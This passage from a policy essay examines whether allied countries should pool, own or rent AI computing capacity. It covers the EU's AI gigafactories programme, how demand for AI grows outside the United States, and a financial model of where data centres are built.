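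European officials say much the same. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called a European AI "essential for our future independence". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described access to computing on this scale as "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. India instead offers foreign data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which may bring the chips to India but leaves them foreign-owned.

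Owning computing capacity could deter a cut-off by reducing the harm it would do. If Europe could keep its hospitals, banks and ministries running on its own chips, a threat to switch off American clouds would be less effective. But owners also need models to run on their chips. Those that lost access to closed American models would have to use their own or ones that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese.

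There was little sign by early 2026 that countries without much capacity were being priced out. The Carnegie paper compared January prices for H100-generation chips on Google's and Amazon's clouds. Prices in most of the ten countries were within about 10% of one another, though South Korea's were 23% higher. However, list prices can fail to reflect a shortage if cloud companies hold prices steady and make smaller customers wait.

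The strongest objection is that the owner still depends on American chips. A European company can own the building, the servers and the power contract and still need the US government's permission to replace the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that operators replace chips every four years. On that assumption, a region that owned its chips would have up to four years after an export ban to negotiate or find another supplier before its stock was mostly obsolete. A renter might have no time at all. That extra time may well be worth paying for, but it doesn't make the region independent.

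### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU's main attempt to own capacity is its AI gigafactories programme, which supports very large AI data centres that industry builds and public authorities help pay for. EuroHPC JU, the supercomputing body the EU shares with European governments, runs the programme and already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories". The most powerful of these, at the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

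The programme has moved slowly. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first chips the same month. By December the site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, while EuroHPC JU still had no formal call for bids. Its *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave the date as "February 2026 or later" and explained that member states had to commit their money first, which was difficult for those that hadn't yet passed their 2026 budgets. In March the European AI Forum warned that the tight timetable was a significant challenge for governments (EAIF, 2026).

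EuroHPC JU finally opened the call on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. A week before that deadline, EuroHPC JU postponed it again to let governments finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The new deadlines were 3 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium sites. Anyone who had already bid had to resubmit.

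As of early December 2026, EuroHPC JU had not yet selected a site. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) scheduled selection for early 2027 and operation within 18 months of selection. The selection date looks tight for the medium sites. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for operation. If EuroHPC JU signs the first contracts in March 2027, the winners will have until September 2028 to open.

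EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes of site, each built in two phases. These are minimums, and bidders may build more at their own expense.

| | Medium site (4 planned) | Large site (3 planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Most the EU will pay, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
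| Most the EU may pay, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |

The amount the EU pays in each phase is

$$E = \min(C,\ 0.17K)$$

where $C$ is the ceiling in the table and $K$ is what the consortium spends on computing equipment in that phase: chips, memory, storage, networking, and the racks, cooling and software that go with them. National governments must at least match $E$. Suppose a large site spends €1 billion on equipment in its first phase. The EU would pay 17% of that, €170 million, and governments another €170 million. The consortium would have to spend nearly €1.2 billion to reach the €200 million ceiling.

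Over both phases, a large site would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to get the full €1 billion from the EU. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, including buildings. A €5 billion site would get at most €850 million, even if all its spending went to equipment.

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) attributes €10 billion of the programme's €30 billion headline figure to public authorities and €20 billion to private investors. Only the first phase is firm. The EU has committed €1 billion to it and member states must match that, so the firm public money is about 7% of the headline figure. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028–34 budget, which it has yet to agree.

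The public money also arrives only once a gigafactory is running. Earlier guidance let bidders choose between an upfront grant and a purchase contract, but the final call offers only the contract. Under it, the EU and governments will pay over five years for computing time at a price agreed in advance. The consortium has to finance construction itself, though it can show lenders the contract. European companies may own much of a gigafactory, but the public authorities will in effect rent capacity in it.

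Europe's control over the sites also has limits. An EU-controlled company must lead each consortium, and the site must keep its operating data under EU law. But a hyperscaler can rent part of a gigafactory as an "anchor customer" and run its own services there outside most of these sovereignty conditions, though the site must still screen its users. EAIF had argued in March for giving European users priority, because public money would otherwise help the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EuroHPC JU wants large customers early to make the sites commercially viable. Both concerns are reasonable, and European sites with too few customers would also do little for sovereignty.

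Interest in the EU's AI gigafactories seems real. Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call was open, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was not one of them. Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits and Ionos as German bidders. Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are bidding together. Portugal has set aside up to €200 million for a site at Sines, on its Atlantic coast. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce says in The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) that German investors are watching that bid but worry about bureaucracy.

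The programme seems unlikely to give Europe the "meaningful share" that Europe 2031 describes. At their minimum full sizes, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of Google's stock at the end of 2025, and draw 930 MW. That is about 3% of the world's capacity in early 2026, and the share will be smaller by the time the sites open. Even a full-size large gigafactory, at 150 MW, would be smaller than Abilene was at the end of 2025. The sites could still be useful to European universities, start-ups and public agencies, which don't need computing on Google's scale.

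### Renting it

Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building a modern AI data centre, and it loses value fast. The investment firm New Street Research, cited in the Carnegie paper, estimates that the annual loss in value of chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill. A government that buys a cluster will probably want a new one in four or five years, whereas it can expect to use a railway for decades.

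An owner also pays for chips while they stand idle, whereas a renter can pay only for the hours it uses. Let $c$ be what an owned chip costs for each hour of its life, busy or not, $u$ the fraction of hours in which someone uses it, and $p$ the hourly rental price of an equivalent chip. Each useful hour costs the owner $c/u$, so owning is cheaper only if

$$u > \frac{c}{p}$$

Carnegie puts the rental price of a GB200 at about $10 an hour in 2026. Suppose owning one costs $5 an hour. The owner then comes out ahead if the chip is busy more than half the time. If newer chips push the rental price down to $6, the owner needs customers 83% of the time to break even. Carnegie assumes chips are busy 70% of the time at a hyperscaler, which can move work between many customers and countries. It would probably be hard to keep a public cluster that serves one country's researchers busier than that.

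The gigafactory plan somewhat reduces the risk of idle machines, because private customers have to fill most of each site. In the first phase of a large site, public authorities would spend up to €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. At Carnegie's prices, a site of that size (20–50 MW) would earn roughly $0.5–1.2 billion a year, so public purchases would be about 8–19% of revenue. If private demand doesn't appear, investors lose more than the taxpayer. But public authorities fix the price of each type of chip for the length of the contract, so they could still overpay if market prices fall. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (September 2026) described the public money as guaranteed demand for the builders and questioned how much sovereignty it would buy.

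Phillips-Robins and colleagues are harsher about the gigafactories' speed. They expect the long consultation and planning process to steer capital into projects that will open much later than commercial ones. More generally, they advise governments not to spend scarce public money on a profitable industry. They think electricity subsidies for data centres are likely to be wasted, and they calculate that India's tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100 MW site; faster permits would cost the treasury far less.

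These critics want more data centres in allied countries, so they are not arguing for renting. But someone who accepts their criticism could reasonably go further and argue that if private companies will build profitable data centres without public help, a government can leave the building to them and spend its money on training people or helping businesses adopt AI. Adoption might even lead to more data centres later, because demand affects a site's returns more than any other factor in Carnegie's model. A 5% rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's lifetime value.

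Renting may also suit countries that are already important in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which makes some of the most advanced chip-making equipment. Spending public money to keep their chip industries ahead could protect these countries from being cut off better than owning a few percent of the world's AI chips would, because the United States needs what they sell. Even Europe 2031, which favours ownership, expects Europe to use its place in the supply chain to get more American chips.

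The main objection to renting is that it works best when capacity is plentiful. The Carnegie paper assumes that rental prices will keep falling as chips age but says they may not fall as fast as in the past. If demand exceeds chip production, prices could rise, and cloud companies might serve their own AI laboratories and largest customers first. A renter can protect itself by reserving chips for several years, but it then pays for idle hours much as an owner does, and it still has no protection if the US government orders the supplier to cut off service. Governments that rent most of their computing will therefore probably want to own enough for defence and intelligence work.

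### What each view takes for granted

| View | Demand | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Will exceed what any one country can power and host | Allies can shorten their approvals if they choose to | Washington will keep its side of the bargain |
| Own | Will fill the chips and outrun supply | The region can build before its share becomes negligible | Owning the site helps even when the chips are American |
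| Rent | Uncertain enough that a long commitment is risky | Private companies will build faster than governments | Suppliers won't cut off an ally that pays |

Much of the disagreement is about what will be scarce. Pooling makes most sense if electricity and permits are the limit, because allies have more of both than the United States does alone. If chips are the limit, early buyers do well and countries that rent by the hour may have to wait. If none of these stays scarce for long, renting is the cheapest choice and the gigafactories could be left with expensive old hardware.

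Whether an ally can own capacity also depends on its size. Europe 2031 is about a whole continent, and the EU can at least aim for 15% of the world's capacity, but Estonia or Portugal could not buy a meaningful share at any realistic price. The gigafactory rules therefore let governments combine their contributions, so that one could put €120 million into a large site and another €80 million. Small allies that want to own part of a large cluster will mostly have to pool with their neighbours.

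## How fast demand grows outside the United States, and how much of it needs local capacity

India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, including the United States. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of Indian operations told the local press that the number of weekly users in India had doubled between January and early November 2026. OpenAI is still adding capacity there, starting with 100 MW, so servers abroad probably handled many of those users' queries. Demand can evidently grow fast without much local capacity. For allied governments planning to build capacity, the important question is how much of their demand would be served badly, or could not lawfully be served, from another continent.

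### How many people use AI

The widest comparison between countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the UAE first at 70.1%, followed by Singapore at 63.4%, Norway at 48.6%, Ireland at 48.4% and France at 47.8%. The United States is 21st at 31.3%, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). Since an earlier round of the estimates, reported in Waters's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the share has risen by 10.7 percentage points in the UAE, 6.7 in Ireland, 4.8 in Singapore and 3.3 in Norway.

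AI use in developed countries rose from 24.7% in the second half of 2025 to 27.5% in the first quarter of 2026. Their lead over developing countries widened by 1.5 points, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), which implies that use in developing countries rose from about 14.1% to 15.4%. The United States moved from 24th to 21st over the same period. American use therefore seems to be growing at about the same pace as use in other rich countries, but from a lower level than in the leading countries.

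Microsoft's measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Microsoft produces it by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to whole populations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, but this matters little for the allied regions.

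OpenAI's figures are a better measure of how much people use AI, because they include the number of messages each country sends per person. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, use grew fastest in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa, and was still growing in North America and Europe. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the rankings. But OpenAI publishes ranks, which don't show how much use grew. A country can climb several places on a small increase if the countries just above it have similar figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it misses much of the work that takes the most computing.

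Anthropic scores countries on their use of its chatbot, Claude, by dividing each country's share of total use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9 and India 0.27. India is so populous that it still ranked among the top five countries in total use, with the United States, Japan, Britain and South Korea. Income explains much of the variation in scores, and a 1% higher GDP per person went with 0.7% more use per person. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country with half another's GDP per person would use Claude about 38% less per person.

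These gaps between countries were not closing quickly. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) found that Claude use in November 2025 remained uneven between countries, while American states were converging fast enough to equalise in two to five years. OpenAI's account of poorer countries catching up may still be right for ordinary chat. Claude has fewer users and is especially popular with programmers, so its use probably depends more on how many people have well-paid computer jobs.

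### Who pays for it

Allied countries look much less advanced when measured by spending rather than use. In September 2025 nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and South Korea, Australia and Singapore each used it more per person than the United States did, Anthropic told Malay Mail (2025). Yet only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The shares differ because subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of that revenue. Most of the rest came from businesses and developers, who pay for what they use, and a large majority of that spending was evidently American.

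*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. With a third of that coming from abroad, foreign customers spent about $1.5 billion. Total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If the foreign share stayed at a third, foreign customers spent about $11 billion, some seven times as much as in all of 2025. Foreign demand can therefore grow this much without growing faster than American demand. Sales by country may not match use by country, because resellers such as Amazon and Google accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and a reseller's customer may use the model in a different country from the one where it signed the contract.

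ChatGPT has a similar imbalance. Almost 90% of its weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, and only about 5% of all users pay, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Advertising may not close the gap soon. Pinterest, The Decoder's comparison, earns $7.64 per American user and 21 cents per user elsewhere.

Revenue is a better guide to computing demand than the number of users. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and customers mostly pay by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Measured by revenue, the allies are behind the United States even where more of their people use AI. Their use is growing at roughly the same rate as America's, and India is catching up in users but not yet in use per person. It is unclear whether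 allied spending is catching up. The best evidence would be each region's share of revenue over the course of 2026.

### How far away a model can be

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each 100 kilometres between user and data centre adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. Typical delays are longer because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds its own delay.

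| Route | Distance | Minimum round trip | Typical round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt–Virginia | 6,500 km | 65 ms | about 90 ms |
| Tokyo–Oregon | 8,000 km | 80 ms | about 100 ms |
| Sydney–California | 12,000 km | 120 ms | about 140 ms |
| Mumbai–Virginia | 12,900 km | 129 ms | about 190 ms |

The time a user waits for a complete answer is roughly

$$T = R + F + \frac{n}{v}$$

where $R$ is the network round trip, $F$ is the time the model takes to produce its first token, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $v$ is the number it writes per second. Suppose a model starts after 0.6 seconds and writes 600 tokens, about 450 words, at 80 tokens a second. The answer takes 8.1 seconds before any network delay. Serving Frankfurt from Virginia adds about 1%, and serving Mumbai from there adds a little over 2%. A new connection needs a few extra round trips to set up encryption, but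 only at the start.

Agents are even less sensitive to distance if they run in the same place as their files. An agent that runs in Virginia but uses software in a Frankfurt office has to send data across the Atlantic at each step. The added delay for a thousand steps would be 90 seconds, which hardly matters in a three-hour task.

Delay matters more in spoken conversation, where people usually answer each other within a few hundred milliseconds. A voice assistant has to detect the end of a sentence, work out a reply and start speaking in about that time, so a delay of 190 ms uses up much of it. Suggestions that appear as a programmer types have a similar limit, and a robot that needs several decisions a second can't wait for replies from another continent. Brookings is right that inference benefits from being near users, but the benefit is small for most written work. Brookings also mentions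 lower bandwidth costs, which are significant for video but trivial for a page of text.

Distance matters much less for training, because no user is waiting for a response. Even voice services can use a nearby data centre in another country. Finland is about 1,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a round trip takes at least 15 ms, and a site in Abu Dhabi could serve Mumbai well. Delay is a reason to have some capacity in Europe or South Asia, but rarely in every country.

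### Law, public contracts and language

Laws on where data may go can require a site within the country, but many are less strict. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets companies send personal data outside Europe if the destination's laws or a suitable contract protect it well enough. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in India, but they may process it abroad if they then delete the foreign copy. Australia is stricter about its national electronic health records, whose operators may not hold or process identifiable records overseas. An AI model running in Virginia could therefore check Indian payments for fraud, but summarising patients' files from the Australian system would require computing capacity in Australia.

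Customers often ask for more local processing than the law requires. Amazon's Bedrock service offers OpenAI's models in India and processes the requests there. Americans want similar assurances, and Sacra notes that Fireworks offers the Chinese model Kimi K3 through US-only connections. An American cloud company can meet any of these requirements by building a data centre in the customer's country. Customers who also want protection from American law need a non-American operator or a sovereign cloud, a separate service designed to keep data and operations under one jurisdiction.

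Control is another reason for governments to insist on local capacity. Bhashini, India's public translation service, works in real time across 11 Indian languages. In February 2026 it moved from foreign clouds to one run by the Indian company Yotta, and its performance improved by about 40%, according to Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. The writer, who heads an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi and has an interest in such moves, says the people in charge didn't want to rely on infrastructure they could not govern. Yotta also supplies more than half of the computing for the IndiaAI Mission, a state programme to develop Indian models.

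Defence ministries usually keep classified work on approved sites, often cut off from the internet, so commercial data centres overseas can't handle it. But public contracts of all kinds are probably a minority of demand in most allied countries. Even at a large EU gigafactory, the planned public purchases would provide perhaps a tenth or a fifth of revenue.

Demand in other languages doesn't by itself require local capacity, since a model in Virginia can answer in Hindi as easily as one in Mumbai. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) notes that models have historically been better in English, which slows their spread elsewhere. Better training data would help close that gap wherever the chips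 are. Language could still make distance matter indirectly, because OpenAI hopes to reach Indians who don't speak English partly through voice, the kind of use that delay affects most.

### What 300 million European users would need

OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Roughly half of its computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. With about a billion users, that gives

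$$w = \frac{1.9\ \text{GW} \times 0.5}{1\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.95\ \text{watts per user}$$

At that rate, 300 million European users, equal to two-thirds of the EU's population, would need about 0.29 GW, which a single large campus could supply. This estimate is rough. OpenAI's inference also serves businesses that build its models into their own products, so ordinary chat takes less than a watt per person. Europeans may also use more or less than the average. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* finds that people in leading countries use three times as much of its models' reasoning as people in lagging ones.

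By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers together used 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI alone. If the others also devoted half of their computing to inference, and Europeans used the same 30% of that inference, European demand would total about 1 GW. Europe 2031 puts Europe's AI capacity at roughly 1.5 GW at the start of 2026, so Europe could have hosted all of that inference if its data centres had done nothing else.

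Agents could change the result completely. Let $N$ be the number of users, $s$ the share who use AI heavily and $m$ how many times as much computing each of them needs. The capacity required is

$$P = N w\,[(1 - s) + s m]$$

OpenAI finds that a typical "power user" uses 7 times as much reasoning as a typical user. Anthropic's accounts suggest something similar for businesses. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before.

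The multiple could be much higher for agents that run all the time. In one biology project, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or roughly 10,500 tokens per agent per hour. An agent running continuously at that rate would use about 250,000 tokens a day, 50 times as much as a chatbot user, assuming the user needs 5,000 a day.

| Use by 300 million Europeans | Average multiple | Capacity, OpenAI alone |
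|---|---|---|
| As at the end of 2025 | 1 | 0.29 GW |
| One in five uses 7 times as much | 2.2 | 0.63 GW |
| One in ten uses 50 times as much | 5.9 | 1.7 GW |
| Everyone uses 9 times as much | 9 | 2.6 GW |
| Everyone uses 50 times as much | 50 | 14 GW |

The last row comes to nearly half of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, so it shows what universal use of agents would require and isn't a forecast for the next few years. The multiples are also imprecise, because rereading stored text takes much less computing per token than writing new text, and customers' spending isn't proportional to electricity use. Better chips will reduce all the figures. OpenAI's H100-equivalents per watt, for example, rose by about 40% in 2025. Even so, the number of Europeans who use AI matters much less than the number who run agents. A country where 60% of people chat with a model may need less capacity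 than one where 10% run agents all day.

Those agents are the easiest part of the load to serve from abroad. Someone who gives an agent a task in the evening and collects the result the next morning won't notice a 90 ms delay. The fastest-growing demand may therefore need a lot of capacity but little of it local, except where the law or the customer requires the data to stay in the country.

### Local capacity with foreign customers

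A lack of nearby chips didn't prevent rapid growth in ordinary chat use in Africa. Computer Weekly reports that Nvidia estimated Africa had about 80 of its GPUs before Cassava, an African technology company, began to install 12,000 in five countries. OpenAI found that Africa and Asia had the fastest relative growth in weekly ChatGPT users after July 2023, though Africa started from a low base. Local capacity might still have brought in more businesses.

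The Gulf has the opposite combination, a lot of planned capacity and few people. The UAE has about 11 million residents. If all of them used ChatGPT at the average rate, they would need about 10 MW. If each used it 50 times as much, they would need about 520 MW, a tenth of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Even after adding residents' use of other AI services and demand from companies and the government, most of a 5 GW campus would have to serve users abroad or train models. G42 already sells inference from Abu Dhabi, and Computer Weekly describes the Emirati plan as renting AI infrastructure to countries that can't build their own.

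Even a full data centre is therefore weak evidence of local demand. Computing was scarce enough in the third quarter of 2026 that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at higher prices, and SpaceX has been renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Developers like these would probably rent spare modern capacity in Norway or South Korea if the price and chips met their needs. EuroHPC JU has decided to let hyperscalers rent part of the EU's gigafactories, which suggests that it also doubts European demand alone would fill them from the start.

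An empty public cluster wouldn't prove that local demand is weak either, because researchers may find the chips too old or the application process too slow. Few operators publish how busy their AI chips are, and fewer say where their users are. Local sites are also harder to keep busy because most of their users sleep at the same time.

The most useful measurement would be the share of a region's inference that customers require to stay there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could provide much of it, since customers of their clouds can often choose between keeping requests in one region and letting the company send them wherever there is room. For each region, the figure would be

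$$\ell = \frac{\text{chip-hours for requests that customers confine to the region}}{\text{chip-hours for all requests from the region's users}}$$

The evidence would be most convincing where the regional option costs more, because customers who chose it would be paying for location. Companies would have to count voice services separately, since some need to be nearby even if the customer has set no rule about location. In the case where 300 million Europeans use nine times as much as at the end of 2025, OpenAI's services would require about 0.5 GW of local capacity if 20% of that use needed it. That is a little over half of what the seven EU gigafactories would draw at their minimum size. If 80% needed it, the requirement would be about 2.1 GW, more than all the AI capacity Europe had at the start of 2026.

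## What decides where data centres are built

Developers have a wide choice of sites for data centres, because training runs don't need to be near users and agents that work overnight can run on almost any continent. Using a financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that time to power, the wait between a data centre's approval and its first running chips, mattered more than electricity prices, land prices or tax breaks, the factors people usually cite. At the chip rental prices of November 2026, this result holds only narrowly.

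### A model of one data centre

The model values a 100 MW AI data centre that a hyperscaler builds on an empty site. It covers ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. The costs are chips and other equipment, construction, cooling, on-site generators, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The revenue comes from renting out Nvidia GB200 chips, at first for $10 an hour each and then for less as newer chips appear. The owner replaces the chips every four years, so the site goes through three sets in its twelve years of operation. The value of the site is

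$$V = \sum_{t} \frac{F_t}{1.06^{t}} + \frac{8\bar{E}}{1.06^{T}}$$

where $F_t$ is the cash the site brings in or uses up in year $t$, $\bar{E}$ is its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and $T$ is the year in which the twelve years end. The 6% is what capital costs a large technology company after inflation. The last term stands for whatever the site is worth after that. For a site in the United States, $V$ comes to roughly $10 billion.

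Several of the model's assumptions are weak. The last term adds about four years' average earnings to the value, and those earnings leave out the cost of new chips, which is the largest expense. The model also assumes that future chips will be as profitable as the GB200, although Nvidia now releases new chips every year.

The model's most important assumption is that a chip earns the same revenue in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that cloud prices are 23% higher in South Korea and conclude that the country may be more competitive than the model shows, but this understates the effect. In the model, 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, so 23% more would add almost 40%. That would probably move South Korea, the second slowest of the ten, into first place. New capacity might soon bring Korean prices down, but even a 5% difference in prices between two countries would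 outweigh most of the other differences in the model.

### What a year's delay costs

| Change to a US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which the buyer pays 60% | $172 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | $61 million |
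| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million |

If a delay moves every payment back by a year, the site loses $1 - 1/1.06$ of its value, or 5.7%, at a 6% discount rate. On $10 billion that is $566 million, which is close to the model's first figure. The model therefore measures little more than the cost of waiting for money.

Some companies would lose much more. The model is based on a company that buys its chips later if its site is delayed, but a company that already has its chips would have to leave them idle. It could lose up to $2.4 billion in revenue from one 100 MW site over a full year without power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that his company's biggest problem is power, not a surplus of chips. The model also leaves out the harm to a frontier developer of falling behind in training its next AI system.

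Land and labour costs matter little because computing equipment makes up 70–80% of the cost of building a data centre, and chips cost about the same everywhere. Building in a country where everything else is 20% cheaper reduces the total by only 4–6%. Land is about 1% of the total. At the average American price for data centre land, 250 acres cost $61 million, and developers outside the established markets pay less. India ranks below the United States despite having much lower construction costs.

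Electricity is a small expense too, at least while the chips are new. Running 100 MW all year at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $66 million, less than 3% of first-year revenue. That share rises as the chips age and their rents fall. If they earn $50 million a month, electricity costs 11% of revenue.

### The rental price behind the result

Cooling and power losses use about 13% of the site's 100 MW, and other computers use a tenth of what is left. That leaves 78 MW for the AI servers, enough for about 39,000 chips at 2 kW each. With customers using them 70% of the time, monthly revenue is

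$$39{,}000 \times \$10 \times 0.7 \times 730\ \text{hours} \approx \$199\ \text{million}$$

This matches the "nearly $200 million" that Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Their chip count may be low. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification sheet from a chip research firm, gives 1.87 kW per chip, including its share of cooling, which would allow about 48,000 chips.

The $10 price is harder to judge because the market moved a lot in 2026. During a shortage in April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, the type of chip inside a GB200 system. Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reported that by late November SpaceX had cut its rent for chips of the same generation from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic was returning chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price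 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the newer B300 at $10.85. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus.

A price of $10 was about right for short rentals at the end of November. Large customers who sign for several years usually pay less. SemiAnalysis' cost model uses $4.00 an hour as the retail price of a GB200 and $1.86 as the cost of owning one at a hyperscaler's volume.

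If the price of computing falls far enough, doubling the electricity price costs a site more than a delay does. A delay costs a fixed share of the site's value, which falls quickly with the price of computing. Doubling the electricity price costs about the same number of dollars whatever the chips earn.

| Price per chip-hour | Monthly revenue | Value of the site | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of doubled electricity |
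|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $219 million | $11.7 billion | $635 million | $441 million |
| $10 | $199 million | $10 billion | $543 million | $441 million |
| $9 | $179 million | $8.3 billion | $451 million | $441 million |
| $8 | $159 million | $6.6 billion | $358 million | $441 million |
| $6 | $120 million | $3.2 billion | $174 million | $441 million |

These figures extend the model's ratio of 8.5% to 5%, and they assume rents stay lower for the life of the site while costs don't change. The two losses are equal at a rent of about $8.90. Below that, a developer would lose more from doubled electricity costs than from a year's delay, and at about $4 the site is worth nothing. If rents fell that far, Nvidia would probably have to charge less for chips, which would restore some of the site's value.

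Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. But they advise governments to put speed far ahead of energy prices, which makes more sense when chips to rent are scarce than when there is a glut.

### Times to power and the ranking

Time to power is shortest in the UAE, at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the ten countries take two to three years. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Each figure averages the times for a site that waits for the grid and a site that starts on its own generators.

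The American estimate has the best evidence. Among 20 large US sites that Epoch AI tracks, those with their own power took or expected to take 13 months on average, while those on the grid took or expected to take 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 because queues are growing and the tracked projects may be unusually fast. The UAE's estimate of 22 months rests largely on a single unfinished project, the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi, so its two-month lead means very little. The estimate of 39 months for Indian sites that wait for the grid comes mainly from two projects by the data centre company Colt.

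The 147 MW first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had power after 13 months, which shows how quickly a data centre can be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast this with six years for a smaller Colt site in Mumbai, but they count those six years from the purchase of the land. Their appendix gives about three and a half years for Colt's Indian projects, a fairer comparison but still more than three times as long as Abilene took.

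The ranking mostly follows these times. A site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. Small changes would rearrange it:

- If American projects took nine months less, the United States would be first. If they took a year longer, it would be fifth.
- If Indian projects took a year less, India would be second.
- India's tax holiday, which the model leaves out because its terms were still unclear, could by itself lift India above the United States.

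The last case partly conflicts with the claim that taxes are secondary. Ordinary tax breaks are worth less than finishing a data centre a year sooner, but a large enough tax break can make up for slow construction, at a high cost to the treasury.

### Grid queues and on-site power

Waiting for the grid is usually the slowest part of a project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these waits, mostly from the International Energy Agency:

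| Place | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| Britain | 5–7 years |
| Tokyo region | More than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | More than 2 years |
| United States as a whole | 1–3 years |

The queues have several causes. A new data centre often needs a new power plant, and connecting a plant to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Grid operators designed the connection process for fewer, larger plants than today's wind and solar farms. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local ones, take more than two years to arrive in North America, compared with one before the pandemic. Power lines are also slow to build. South Korea's line from its east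 coast to the Seoul area is eight years late.

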